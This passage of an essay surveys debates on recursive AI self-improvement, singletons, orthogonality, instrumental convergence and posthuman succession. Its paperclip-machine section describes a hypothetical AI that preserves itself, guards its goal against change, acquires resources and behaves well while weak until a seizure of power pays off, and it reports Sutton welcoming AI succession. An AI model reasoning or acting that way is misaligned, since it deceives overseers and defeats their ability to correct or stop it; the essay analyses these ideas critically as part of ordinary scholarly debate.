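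A simpler test gave a similar result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked which proposal each model preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people agree with one another about 77% of the time.

How much these weaknesses matter for self-improvement depends on how much AI progress needs open-ended research rather than steady improvement against a clear target. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. If most gains keep coming from many small changes, as Genewein and colleagues found they did in the past, agents could drive a good deal of progress without writing a paper that a conference would accept.

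### What the laboratories report

The laboratories have data on their own research that outsiders lack. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company's research staff got 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every eight hours of human labour. The agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI also said that it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

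Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

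Infobae also describes where the ideas came from, which matters more for a self-improvement loop than how much work agents do. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The post-training researchers still credited only people. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

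Anthropic has made a stronger claim, reported by The Decoder, that people make only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions when Claude works on AI development. Yet Anthropic also judged that Claude Opus 5 is "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Both can be true, because a count of decisions weights choosing an experiment's setting the same as choosing a research programme. OpenAI stated in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that no model in that family reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

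The closest the laboratories have come to showing one model building another is GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna, a smaller and cheaper model in the same family. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention it. As in Conitzer's experiment, the resulting model was weaker than the one that trained it, so even this case does not show a model building one better than itself.

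Company reports also lean towards successes, which METR (2026) cites as one reason it is hard to generalise from them. Measuring whether models improve faster avoids that problem, but it gives an answer only after the fact, and one must still separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra chips. Figures on research activity are weaker evidence still. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that OpenAI's measures of rising activity do not on their own show that science is moving faster.

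### Why a speed-up need not become an explosion

People can read the same facts as either the start of Good's feedback loop or researchers using better tools. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes both readings, which differ on whether the speed-up in research grows.

If agents do only part of the research, the part left to people limits the total gain, however good the agents become. So far, agents are good at running experiments but weak at deciding what to test and interpreting the results. Better agents with the same weaknesses could make research much faster, but the pace would then level off unless later agents also took over choosing experiments and interpreting results.

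Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how complete automation would have to be for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues had found the loop still too weak for this, but their model left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn added it, assuming that the TasteVal trend continues and carries over to the much larger experiments of a real laboratory. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider likely for the return to better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

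Jaffe and Sherburn put the same trend into the AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues built to forecast AI progress. The share of simulations in which better taste alone produces a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations. One of their assumptions is that models improve as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments. Nobody has measured whether this is true, and the rejected papers are a reason to doubt it.

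Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be less than twice as strong. The gap between these two careful estimates shows how little anyone can yet measure. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology.

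### The claim that sixty years have brought no validation

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Mohamed El Louadi (2025), a management scholar at the University of Tunis, thinks the hypothesis has had long enough to be tested. He writes that sixty years after Good's paper there were "exactly zero instances" of the process it describes, and that talk of superintelligence distracts people from job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. But Good's argument starts from a machine that is better than every person at designing machines, and no such machine existed in those sixty years, so the lack of examples is weak evidence against the hypothesis.

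Some of El Louadi's evidence was weak when he wrote. He uses a graph of falling model error to show that no acceleration has occurred, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a known scaling law, not from measured errors, so it could not have shown a speed-up from better algorithms. He also notes that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But no model can score above 100%, so gains must shrink as scores approach that limit.

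Later results count against other parts of his case. El Louadi's paper, dated 30 November 2025, said that no inflection point had appeared. Jaffe and Sherburn's statistical test places a sharp break in research efficiency eleven days later, at the release of GPT-5.2, although final scores show no such break. He also wrote that attempts at self-improvement level off after one or two cycles. In TasteVal, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 of their 40 hours, compared with 21% for GPT-5. His point that every major architectural idea came from people still mostly holds, but accounts of how OpenAI developed GPT-6.2 Astra make it less certain. Still, no one has shown an AI system improving itself in a sustained, open-ended way without people, so his central claim stands.

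Some of the field's most prominent researchers nevertheless treat an explosion as a possibility worth planning for. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a joint 2026 paper, was signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and by Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, among others. Clark and Pachocki can see internal data that outsiders can't, which gives their names some weight, but their companies benefit when people expect rapid progress. The question in the title is what would follow if automation set off an explosion, and one can take it seriously while doubting that automation will do so.

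Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who all co-wrote the study with the rejected papers, hold a position of this kind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think it will matter more how fast people and institutions change than how fast capabilities improve. Their position is harder to refute than El Louadi's because they predict improvements on benchmarks.

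They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. The 2026 experiments are better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the older Claude Opus 4.5 kept 40% of its multiplier and the newer Opus 5.0 kept 49%, so on this small sample the newer model lost no more than the older one. But hiding the scoring method makes a task only mildly open-ended, and no one has yet repeated the test with unpublished papers on successive generations of models to see whether the grades improve.

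## Would it be a single agent with fixed goals?

People who imagine a superintelligence usually assume that it would act as a single agent and that its goals would stay the same as its intelligence grew. Both assumptions are disputed. They are also connected, because an agent without rivals can keep a goal that might have put it at a disadvantage against competitors.

### One agent or many?

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and can control such things as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all count. A singleton may contain many different agents that pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does, so the term leaves open how many minds exist.

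An AI project could create a singleton by gaining what Bostrom's 2014 book calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. A head start matters more in a faster takeoff. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A singleton of this kind therefore needs a takeoff that is fast compared with the gaps between projects, rivals who can't steal or copy the leader's methods in time, and a leader willing to use its advantage.

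Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because of the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and nation states to international organisations. That trend is weak support for a takeover by one AI, since a world government would fit it equally well. He also expected better surveillance to make a singleton easier to form and cryptography to make some kinds harder.

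In a multipolar outcome, several superintelligences, or the organisations that own them, hold one another in check. This requires a takeoff slow enough for followers to keep up, or ideas that spread quickly, as Hanson expects. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book that the balance might not last, because one party could pull ahead later. He thought that rival powers might run arms races that a singleton would prevent, but also that a bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it or take in its people, as can happen when one state among many stagnates.

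Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI to behave as one coherent optimizer, steering the world as if it had a single consistent ranking of outcomes. The usual argument for this is that if an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. An agent that wants to keep its resources therefore has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

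In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considered a parallel argument about inconsistent beliefs and found that it gives no strong general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that doesn't expect to meet traders who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of removing them. Yudkowsky's picture therefore requires a strong pressure towards consistency that acts on the whole system, not just on separate parts of it.

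The engineer Eric Drexler doubted that superintelligence had to be a single agent with fixed goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected that researchers had borrowed the idea of a rational agent from idealised models of human decision makers, while real AI systems were quite unlike minds. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which general intelligence belongs to a collection of systems that each perform tasks. A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to simulate them and a third to plan trials, and none of them would have any aim for the company's future. Developing new AI can itself be a service, so recursive self-improvement could happen without any agent that wanted to improve itself.

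Agents still exist in Drexler's model. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* quotes his description of them as "a class of service-providing products", which people build when they find them useful. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that a base of technology is not in itself an agent. His model depends on combinations of services matching a unified agent at every kind of work, including long projects that nobody can fully specify in advance. As a forecast, it also depends on people having no strong reason to prefer agents, which is the weaker assumption. Someone who wants an AI to make money by whatever legal means it can find wants an agent. The research agents of 2026, which worked for days without help, show that developers build such systems, although each was still carrying out a task that someone else had set.

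How far the services model holds may depend on how much less efficient general systems are than specialized ones. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that a system built for a narrow purpose can ignore features of the world that don't affect it and reuse solutions to recurring problems. A fully general system gives up these advantages. If they make specialists much more efficient, many specialists would do most of the work. If the difference is small, one general system or a few could do it.

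Genewein and colleagues describe two ways in which the millions of instances of a single superintelligence might organise themselves. One is a "super-collective" of nearly identical copies that continually share what they learn. Experience would spread among them far faster than it does among people, because engineers can copy a digital system together with its memory, and similar copies can even exchange the adjustments that training makes to them. The other is a shifting mixture of very different specialists that compete as firms do in a market. Genewein and colleagues don't say which is more likely. A super-collective needs copying and communication to take few resources and the copies to stay alike, while a mixture of specialists needs the gains from specialisation to outweigh the losses from bargaining and conflict.

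Whether a super-collective would be one agent or many depends on its members' goals. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that software minds that copy themselves and swap skills might form a "functional soup", and that it might be better to tell agents apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. A million copies that all want a certain company to succeed act like one agent, but if each wants the largest reward for itself, they are rivals even though their code is identical.

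### One machine and its paperclips

Bostrom's 2012 paper named the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. A hypothetical machine might have the only final goal of maximising the number of paperclips that will ever exist.

According to the orthogonality thesis, this machine could be superintelligent, because more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Yudkowsky argues for the same conclusion with a thought experiment in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry he wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital. Suppose an alien credibly offered people a million dollars for each paperclip they made. They would have no special difficulty working out which plan leads to the most paperclips, and they would remember to eat, do research and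 stay on good terms with their suppliers along the way. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can work out the same plan.

Instrumental convergence concerns what this machine would do. Bostrom listed five aims that would help with a wide range of final goals, and all five apply here:

- **Self-preservation.** The machine will make more paperclips if it is still running next year.
- **Goal-content integrity.** If it came to want something else, it would make fewer, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal.
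- **Cognitive enhancement.** A cleverer machine finds better plans.
- **Better technology.** It gets more paperclips from each tonne of steel.
- **Resources.** More steel and energy mean more paperclips.

The machine need not be hostile to people to come into conflict with them, because they compete for the same resources and might switch it off. While it is weak, cooperating may be its best plan. Suppose cooperation would yield a billion paperclips, a successful seizure of power a trillion, and a failed attempt none. A machine that maximises the expected number of paperclips will attempt the seizure as soon as its chance of success exceeds one in a thousand. Years of good behaviour before then would not be evidence that it cared about people.

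A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it had finished, it could use spare resources to check that there were 32, and then to check again. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would keep checking, and keep acquiring the means to check, as long as nothing else was worth more to it.

Bostrom also allowed for exceptions. Resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent without advanced technology, and he wrote that rival superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understood. An agent might even change its own final goal on purpose, for example to convince a trading partner that it will keep its promises.

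Other philosophers doubt that the thesis is strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its leading defences don't show that AI systems will seek enough power to endanger humanity, which is a stronger claim than that power would help with most goals. He examines mathematical results by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which roughly show that for most goals the best policy keeps options open. In a simple case, a machine can either be off for good or stay on and choose among three other states. If each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, it will avoid being switched off three times in four. That calculation treats the machine's goal as drawn at random, whereas developers choose their training methods with particular behaviour in mind.

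*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the claim contains some truth but is of limited use for prediction. The claim is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. The example above also depended entirely on the machine's odds.

### Possible, easy or likely?

Much of the disagreement over orthogonality comes from using one name for claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that a superintelligence with a strange goal is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls the name a poor choice for this claim because it suggests that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated among the systems people will actually build. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship between intelligence and goals, or only an extremely weak one.

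Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In the weak form, an agent that optimises for paperclips is possible. In the strong form, such an agent need not be complicated, inefficient or unable to understand its own workings, and pursuing the goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to make paperclips. Even the strong form is only about which agents are possible. It doesn't mean that every kind of AI can have every goal, or that engineers would want to build a paperclip machine.

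| Claim | Bostrom | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could have almost any final goal | Yes, with a few minor exceptions | Yes, in the weak form |
| A strange goal needs no special complexity or defect in the mind | Not part of his thesis | Yes, in the strong form |
| A simple goal is easier to build in than human values | Yes, "probably" | Yes |
| Present training methods would give a superintelligence goals its makers did not want | A danger, to which his 2012 paper attaches no probability | Yes, in his 2025 book with Soares |
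| Every goal is equally likely to arise | No | No |

Only the fourth claim is a forecast about real systems, and the first two don't support it on their own. If strange minds are possible, people could build one by mistake, and it would not automatically correct itself. Estimating how likely that mistake is requires evidence about training. Bostrom warned in a footnote that logical possibility does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings.

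### Could intelligence reshape its goals?

An old objection to the orthogonality thesis comes from moral realism, the view that some things are objectively worth pursuing. According to *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a mind vastly smarter than John von Neumann would discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and if it were rational, it would change its goals. After considering replies to this argument, the author was about 50% confident in the thesis. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty makes moral facts motivating. Yudkowsky adds that a machine could predict exactly what people will say about right and wrong without being guided by any of it.

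Another objection comes from evolutionary biology. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a strict separation of intelligence from values is unrealistic, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with an organism's needs, so what it learns depends on what it must do to survive. This holds for animals, but Bostrom had already used evolution to draw the opposite conclusion about machines. He argued that an alien that evolved would probably care about food, injury and offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

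Critics have also accused Bostrom of assuming his conclusion by defining intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, which excludes choosing the ends. One critic imagines a medical treatment that greatly increases a drug addict's intelligence, and asks why we should assume the craving would stay the same. The example shows that goals may change as intelligence grows, but not that they must, or in which direction.

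### Land's "will-to-think"

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described self-preservation, efficiency and the acquisition of resources as "basic drives" of advanced AI. Bostrom developed this idea into his convergent aims, which he treats as means to other goals. The British philosopher Nick Land, who elsewhere treats capital itself as the process that becomes intelligent, argued in a series of blog posts in the 2010s that these drives are the only real ends, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. He considers the greatest of them to be intelligence's drive to improve itself.

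His best-known argument alters a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took it. In the same way, a paperclip machine would refuse to turn itself into something that cares about people. Yudkowsky calls this reflective stability, and it is his main reason for expecting goals to stay fixed.

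Land replied that this Gandhi can judge the change in advance, whereas a mind about to become much more intelligent cannot. Land's pill would vastly increase Gandhi's intelligence, and it might also change his values, even radically, in ways he could work out only after taking it. Land calls the desire to take this pill the "will-to-think". To refuse it, Gandhi must trust some other guide to what he should do more than he trusts intelligence. Land considers that position self-defeating, because anyone who defends it by reasoning is already relying on thought. He also thinks that, in practice, minds that refuse would fall behind minds that accept.

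One reply on LessWrong was that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for another way to become more intelligent that puts less of what he values at risk, or first try to understand what it means to preserve a value. Another reply was that some people who think hard about the foundations of ethics conclude that they should keep the values they have. Land's self-defeat argument also overlooks that someone can use reason to conclude that a particular change to their own mind is too risky, just as a surgeon can use medical knowledge to advise against an operation.

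However, the altered pill does weaken the case for fixed goals, even without the will-to-think. Suppose the paperclip machine expects the pill to make it a hundred times as productive, with a one-in-ten chance that it will stop caring about paperclips. The pill multiplies its expected output by about ninety, so it takes the pill. An agent that cares only about its goal can therefore accept a risk of losing that goal, and an agent that faces many such choices could well lose it eventually, though nothing in this case makes intelligence the new goal.

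### The argument from selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a pseudonymous essay from April 2026, defends Land's conclusion on narrower grounds. It accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality. But it disputes that real systems would stay bound to a goal as narrow as making paperclips after training, self-modification and competition. It argues that among agents that arise, last, improve themselves and compete, those whose goals lead directly to more intelligence and more options should have an advantage.

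The reason is that a paperclip machine must do extra work that its rivals avoid. As its understanding of physics deepens, it must keep translating "paperclip", a rough human notion of bent wire, into the terms it now thinks in. It must also resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive. Bostrom had allowed for something similar in 2012, writing that an agent might discard part of its goals if storing them took more resources than their likely importance justified.

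A small disadvantage takes time to matter. Suppose the paperclip machine grows by 9% a month and a rival without that disadvantage grows by 10%. If they start at the same size, the rival is about 12% larger after one year and about three times as large after ten. In a takeoff that lasts months, the paperclip machine could win before the disadvantage mattered.

The essay calls this question the crux, since a foolish goal may need to win only once. It answers that a singleton would still have to repair itself, police its own copies and guard against surprises, so it could not stop thinking. That is true, but a singleton could think hard in service of a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, and it would have no rivals to outcompete it. The argument from selection is therefore strongest in a world of many competing agents and weakest under a singleton.

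The author also cites human history as evidence. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet they use birth control, build particle colliders and ruin their lives over chess, so their goals seem to have become more general as they became more intelligent. These new goals have spread in many directions, though, and plenty of intelligent people care more about their families than about becoming more intelligent.

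Some readers on LessWrong replied that the essay attacks a claim nobody makes, that competition would produce every goal equally often. They called this claim trivially false and said the thesis concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build. The essay's defenders answered that people do cite the thesis against the suggestion that a real AI would come to have richer goals than paperclips, and that the weak form doesn't justify this.

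Another objection uses Land's own appeal to selection against him. Thinking uses energy, so competition should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't justify the energy it uses. The winners might be self-copying probes that, like locusts, are just intelligent enough to spread and consume. The reply was that intelligence also finds new sources of energy, and that humans, the most intelligent species on Earth, have more power over their surroundings than any other species. Both can be right at different times, since intelligence can be an advantage while there are discoveries left to make and a disadvantage once there are none.

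A third reply was that two minds with the goal of "more intelligence" could still do entirely different things with the universe, because there are endlessly many ways to become more intelligent and endlessly many subjects to think about.

Some of the disagreement is about how the mind is built. One of Land's defenders imagines an AI in which a simple component scores possible futures while the other components grow steadily more intelligent. The other components might develop drives of their own and learn to work around the scoring component. Researchers who share Yudkowsky's outlook can accept this, since they also expect training to produce goals nobody chose, but they think the system would then settle on some final goal and protect it. Land's defender names observations that would count against the argument from selection, such as self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary inherited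 goals without drifting towards a general pursuit of options. Nobody has yet built a system that rewrites itself extensively enough to test this.

### Must self-improvement bring wisdom?

Land doesn't expect a superintelligence to be kind. Proponents of the superwisdom thesis are more hopeful, and think self-improvement must make a machine wise. To rewrite itself, a system has to tell good changes from bad ones. They argue that it can do this only if it recognises objectively valuable features of the world, such as elegance and efficiency, and that it would then apply the same judgement to its own goals and give up pointless ones, such as maximising paperclips.

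For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, this begs the question. The paperclip machine does need a standard for good changes, but it already has one, by which a change is good if it leads to more paperclips. The conclusion that it would judge its goal by some other standard assumes that enough intelligence brings that standard with it, which is what the thesis was supposed to prove. Saying that a machine without the standard isn't truly intelligent doesn't help. As Arbital puts it, redefining the word doesn't change the machine's behaviour or power.

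*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defines intelligence as optimising for a goal taken as given, and wisdom as judging whether that goal is worth pursuing. On this account, making a system more intelligent doesn't make it wiser, so designers have to provide for wisdom separately. The paper acknowledges that the boundary isn't sharp and that wisdom is harder to measure, because there are benchmarks for intelligence but, at best, evidence from particular cases for wisdom.

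## Would humans become post-human, or be replaced?

If a superintelligence kept a goal as narrow as making paperclips, it would have no reason to spare anyone. One with better goals might improve people, govern them or leave them alone. Among writers who expect superintelligence, some expect people to become posthuman, others expect machines to replace them, and a few welcome replacement. A third possibility, which AI executives argued over in public in November 2026, is that people survive much as they are but no longer run their own affairs.

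### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom's 2008 essay argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for most people now alive. Bostrom sets aside the cost, the risk and the effects on society, so a reader could accept both claims and still oppose every actual attempt to become posthuman.

To support the first claim, he argues that people already want more of what posthumans would have, such as long and healthy lives, and that they often understate how much. In one survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol. He adds that greater capacities would open up many more possible lives, and compares people today to a tribe that has never left its valley but can reasonably guess that the land beyond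 contains something valuable. The comparison makes it likely that some posthuman lives would be excellent, but it doesn't show how common they would be. The wider range presumably also includes lives worse than any human has lived.

The second claim is harder to defend, because a good life for a posthuman might not be a good life for you. Bostrom imagines Joe Bloggs turning into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn's life may be better, but Bloggs would lose his memories, aims and personality in the change, so he might not survive it. Bostrom thinks a person could survive becoming posthuman if the change were gradual and freely chosen at each step, added capacities without removing old ones, and left her with her memories, many of her basic desires and her relationships. The change need not meet every one of these conditions. Children gain far greater mental powers as they grow up, and few people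 think this is bad for them.

The analogy between becoming posthuman and growing up is imperfect, because adults can tell a child what growing up is like, but nobody can yet describe posthuman life from experience. Bostrom also accepts that the change could be bad for particular people, such as a man whose deepest commitment is to a wife who doesn't want him to become posthuman.

His conditions assume that the individual sets the pace of change. In his 2014 book, Bostrom worried that competition might set it instead. Minds that discarded whatever didn't help them compete, possibly including consciousness, could build what he called "a Disneyland without children", an immensely productive society with nobody in it to enjoy the results.

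In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that superintelligence is safe, its benefits are widely shared, and technology can do every practical task better than people can. He treats losing paid work as the smaller problem, since people could fill their time with hobbies, exercise and bringing up children. The larger problem is that these activities could also lose some of their point, because a drug might keep people just as fit as exercise does and a robot might be a better parent. People could also adjust their own moods and desires directly. Bostrom is now asking what people would use greater capacities for, after asking in the 2008 essay whether they would be good to have.

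Bostrom argues that people would still have pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and things only they can do because others want them in particular to do it. Golfers, for example, already play even though a machine could put the ball in the hole. It is less clear whether a life of such goals would satisfy people who now value being needed.

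### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about the singularity. In *Sites* (1996), an online message he posted at seventeen, he announced an essay whose "Interim Meaning of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". On that view, it mattered little whether people became the successors or built them.

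By 2004, Yudkowsky thought the difference between humans becoming post-human and being replaced could decide whether anything good survived. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he warned that an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He described wiping out humanity as the easier problem, because it requires only a self-improving AI with no reliable way to keep a well-chosen goal. In essays from 2008, he explained that he had once assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it. He came to accept the orthogonality thesis instead.

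He did not turn against posthuman minds as such. His 2004 proposal allows people to become something they could not now recognise, provided they get there by steps they would endorse. Suppose Fred must choose between two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses wrongly that the diamond is there. His decision is for box A, but in another sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls that second sense Fred's volition, and proposed that the first superintelligence should act on the volition of humanity as a whole. It would proceed roughly as follows:

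1. **Extrapolate each person.** The AI predicts what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the killing drops out.
2. **Extrapolate people together.** Fred would not grow up alone, so the AI also models how people would influence one another.
3. **Measure how reliable the prediction is.** "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is and "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the Fred of today.
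4. **Look for agreement.** A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity can block a weak, muddled one held by 60%.
5. **Act cautiously on what remains.** The AI needs much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, the AI should stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes, but it shouldn't make anyone eat more.
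6. **Stop when the result is too chaotic.** Instead of guessing, the AI suspends itself, shuts down or calls a programmer.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the method: nobody knows how to build such a system, and human values may not converge. The method addresses the second problem by having the AI act only where people's wishes agree and leave other options open, so a deeply divided humanity might get very little help. The method also cannot settle whom to include, because that choice comes before the procedure starts. Yudkowsky considered his essay on the method obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because it confused a starting point for an AI with a description of a pleasant future.

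### Why Yudkowsky thinks value is fragile

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing worth having. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the single best experience available and repeat it, unchanged, for as long as the universe allowed. A person would see that future as a nearly total loss, although the mind lacks only one value.

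The example shows that losing one value can ruin everything, but not that losing any one of them would. A civilisation without humour would be poorer than ours but would still contain love, curiosity and friendship. Yudkowsky needs the stronger claim that a mind whose goals came about by accident would lack at least one of the values that the others depend on, and probably most of them.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give a superintelligence strange preferences that only partly resemble what its makers wanted. They argue that it would not need people as workers or trading partners, and that even if it wanted companions, it would be unlikely to prefer humans as they are. They conclude that it would use the Earth's matter and energy for its own ends, and that what it built would contain nothing people care about. That conclusion counts against the hope that an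 alien successor would at least be wise or happy.

Bostrom's optimism about posthuman lives is compatible with this, because he claims only that some possible ones would be excellent, not that present methods would lead to them.

### Kurzweil's merger and Moravec's children

Kurzweil expects people and machines to merge, so he foresees no struggle between them. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels would link its neurons to computers. He placed the singularity in 2045, a date he kept in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In his view, the resulting civilisation would be "still human", although it would no longer depend on biology.

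On his figures, the machine part would eventually do almost all the thinking. If it did a million times as much as the brain it was attached to, the brain's direct contribution would be negligible. Whether to call this a merger or a replacement would then depend on whether the machine part still carried on the person's aims.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted replacement and described it as inheritance. *Mind Children* (1988) presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would support their makers for a time and then leave to seek their own fortunes while their ageing parents faded away. He also proposed a way for individuals to join them. A robot surgeon would replace a conscious patient's brain layer by layer with a computer simulation, and the patient could check at each stage that nothing felt different. Moravec thought the patient would survive,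 because he took a person to be a pattern that can move from one material to another. But a computer could run the same pattern twice, and the two resulting people couldn't both be the original patient.

Moravec's comparison of machines to children is comforting because parents usually have much in common with their children and can influence how they turn out. A machine without human feelings or aims would resemble a child only in that people had made it.

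### Sutton's case for accepting succession

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the method by which AI learns from rewards, thinks people should welcome their successors. He gave a four-step argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
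3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Richard Sutton concludes that succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. This covers both senses of "post-human", so it leaves open whether people would become the successors or be replaced by them. He argues first that nobody could stop the process, because no government or organization unifies humanity. A singleton in Bostrom's sense might be able to stop it, as might a treaty that enough states enforced. His fourth step, that the most intelligent things eventually gain resources and power, fits humanity's rise over other animals but fits differences among people much less well, since the cleverest people rarely rule. Sutton also assumes that a very intelligent system would act for itself, which Drexler's service-providing systems would not.

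Sutton adds reasons to be pleased. He thinks building a mind would be a triumph because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own. He also sees it as the universe's fourth great stage, after dust formed stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. In this stage, intelligent things are designed, and their designers can understand and change them. In *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development and wants people to embrace it with courage and pride. He told Patel that we can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring or as strangers.

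Patel accepted all four steps but not the consolation. He pointed out that Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. He suggested treating AI the way parents treat their children, trying to make them honest and unwilling to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, then agreed that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because if succession will happen whatever people want, those who object cannot refuse it.

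### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden doubts that anyone can judge posthumans by human standards in advance, as the writers discussed so far have done. His disconnection thesis starts from the "wide human", meaning people together with the technology and institutions they live by. A delivery robot is part of the wide human because it exists only as long as people have a use for it. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) describes becoming posthuman as gaining independence as an agent. If robots began mining their own materials, repairing themselves and building new robots for their own purposes, they would have disconnected from the wide human.

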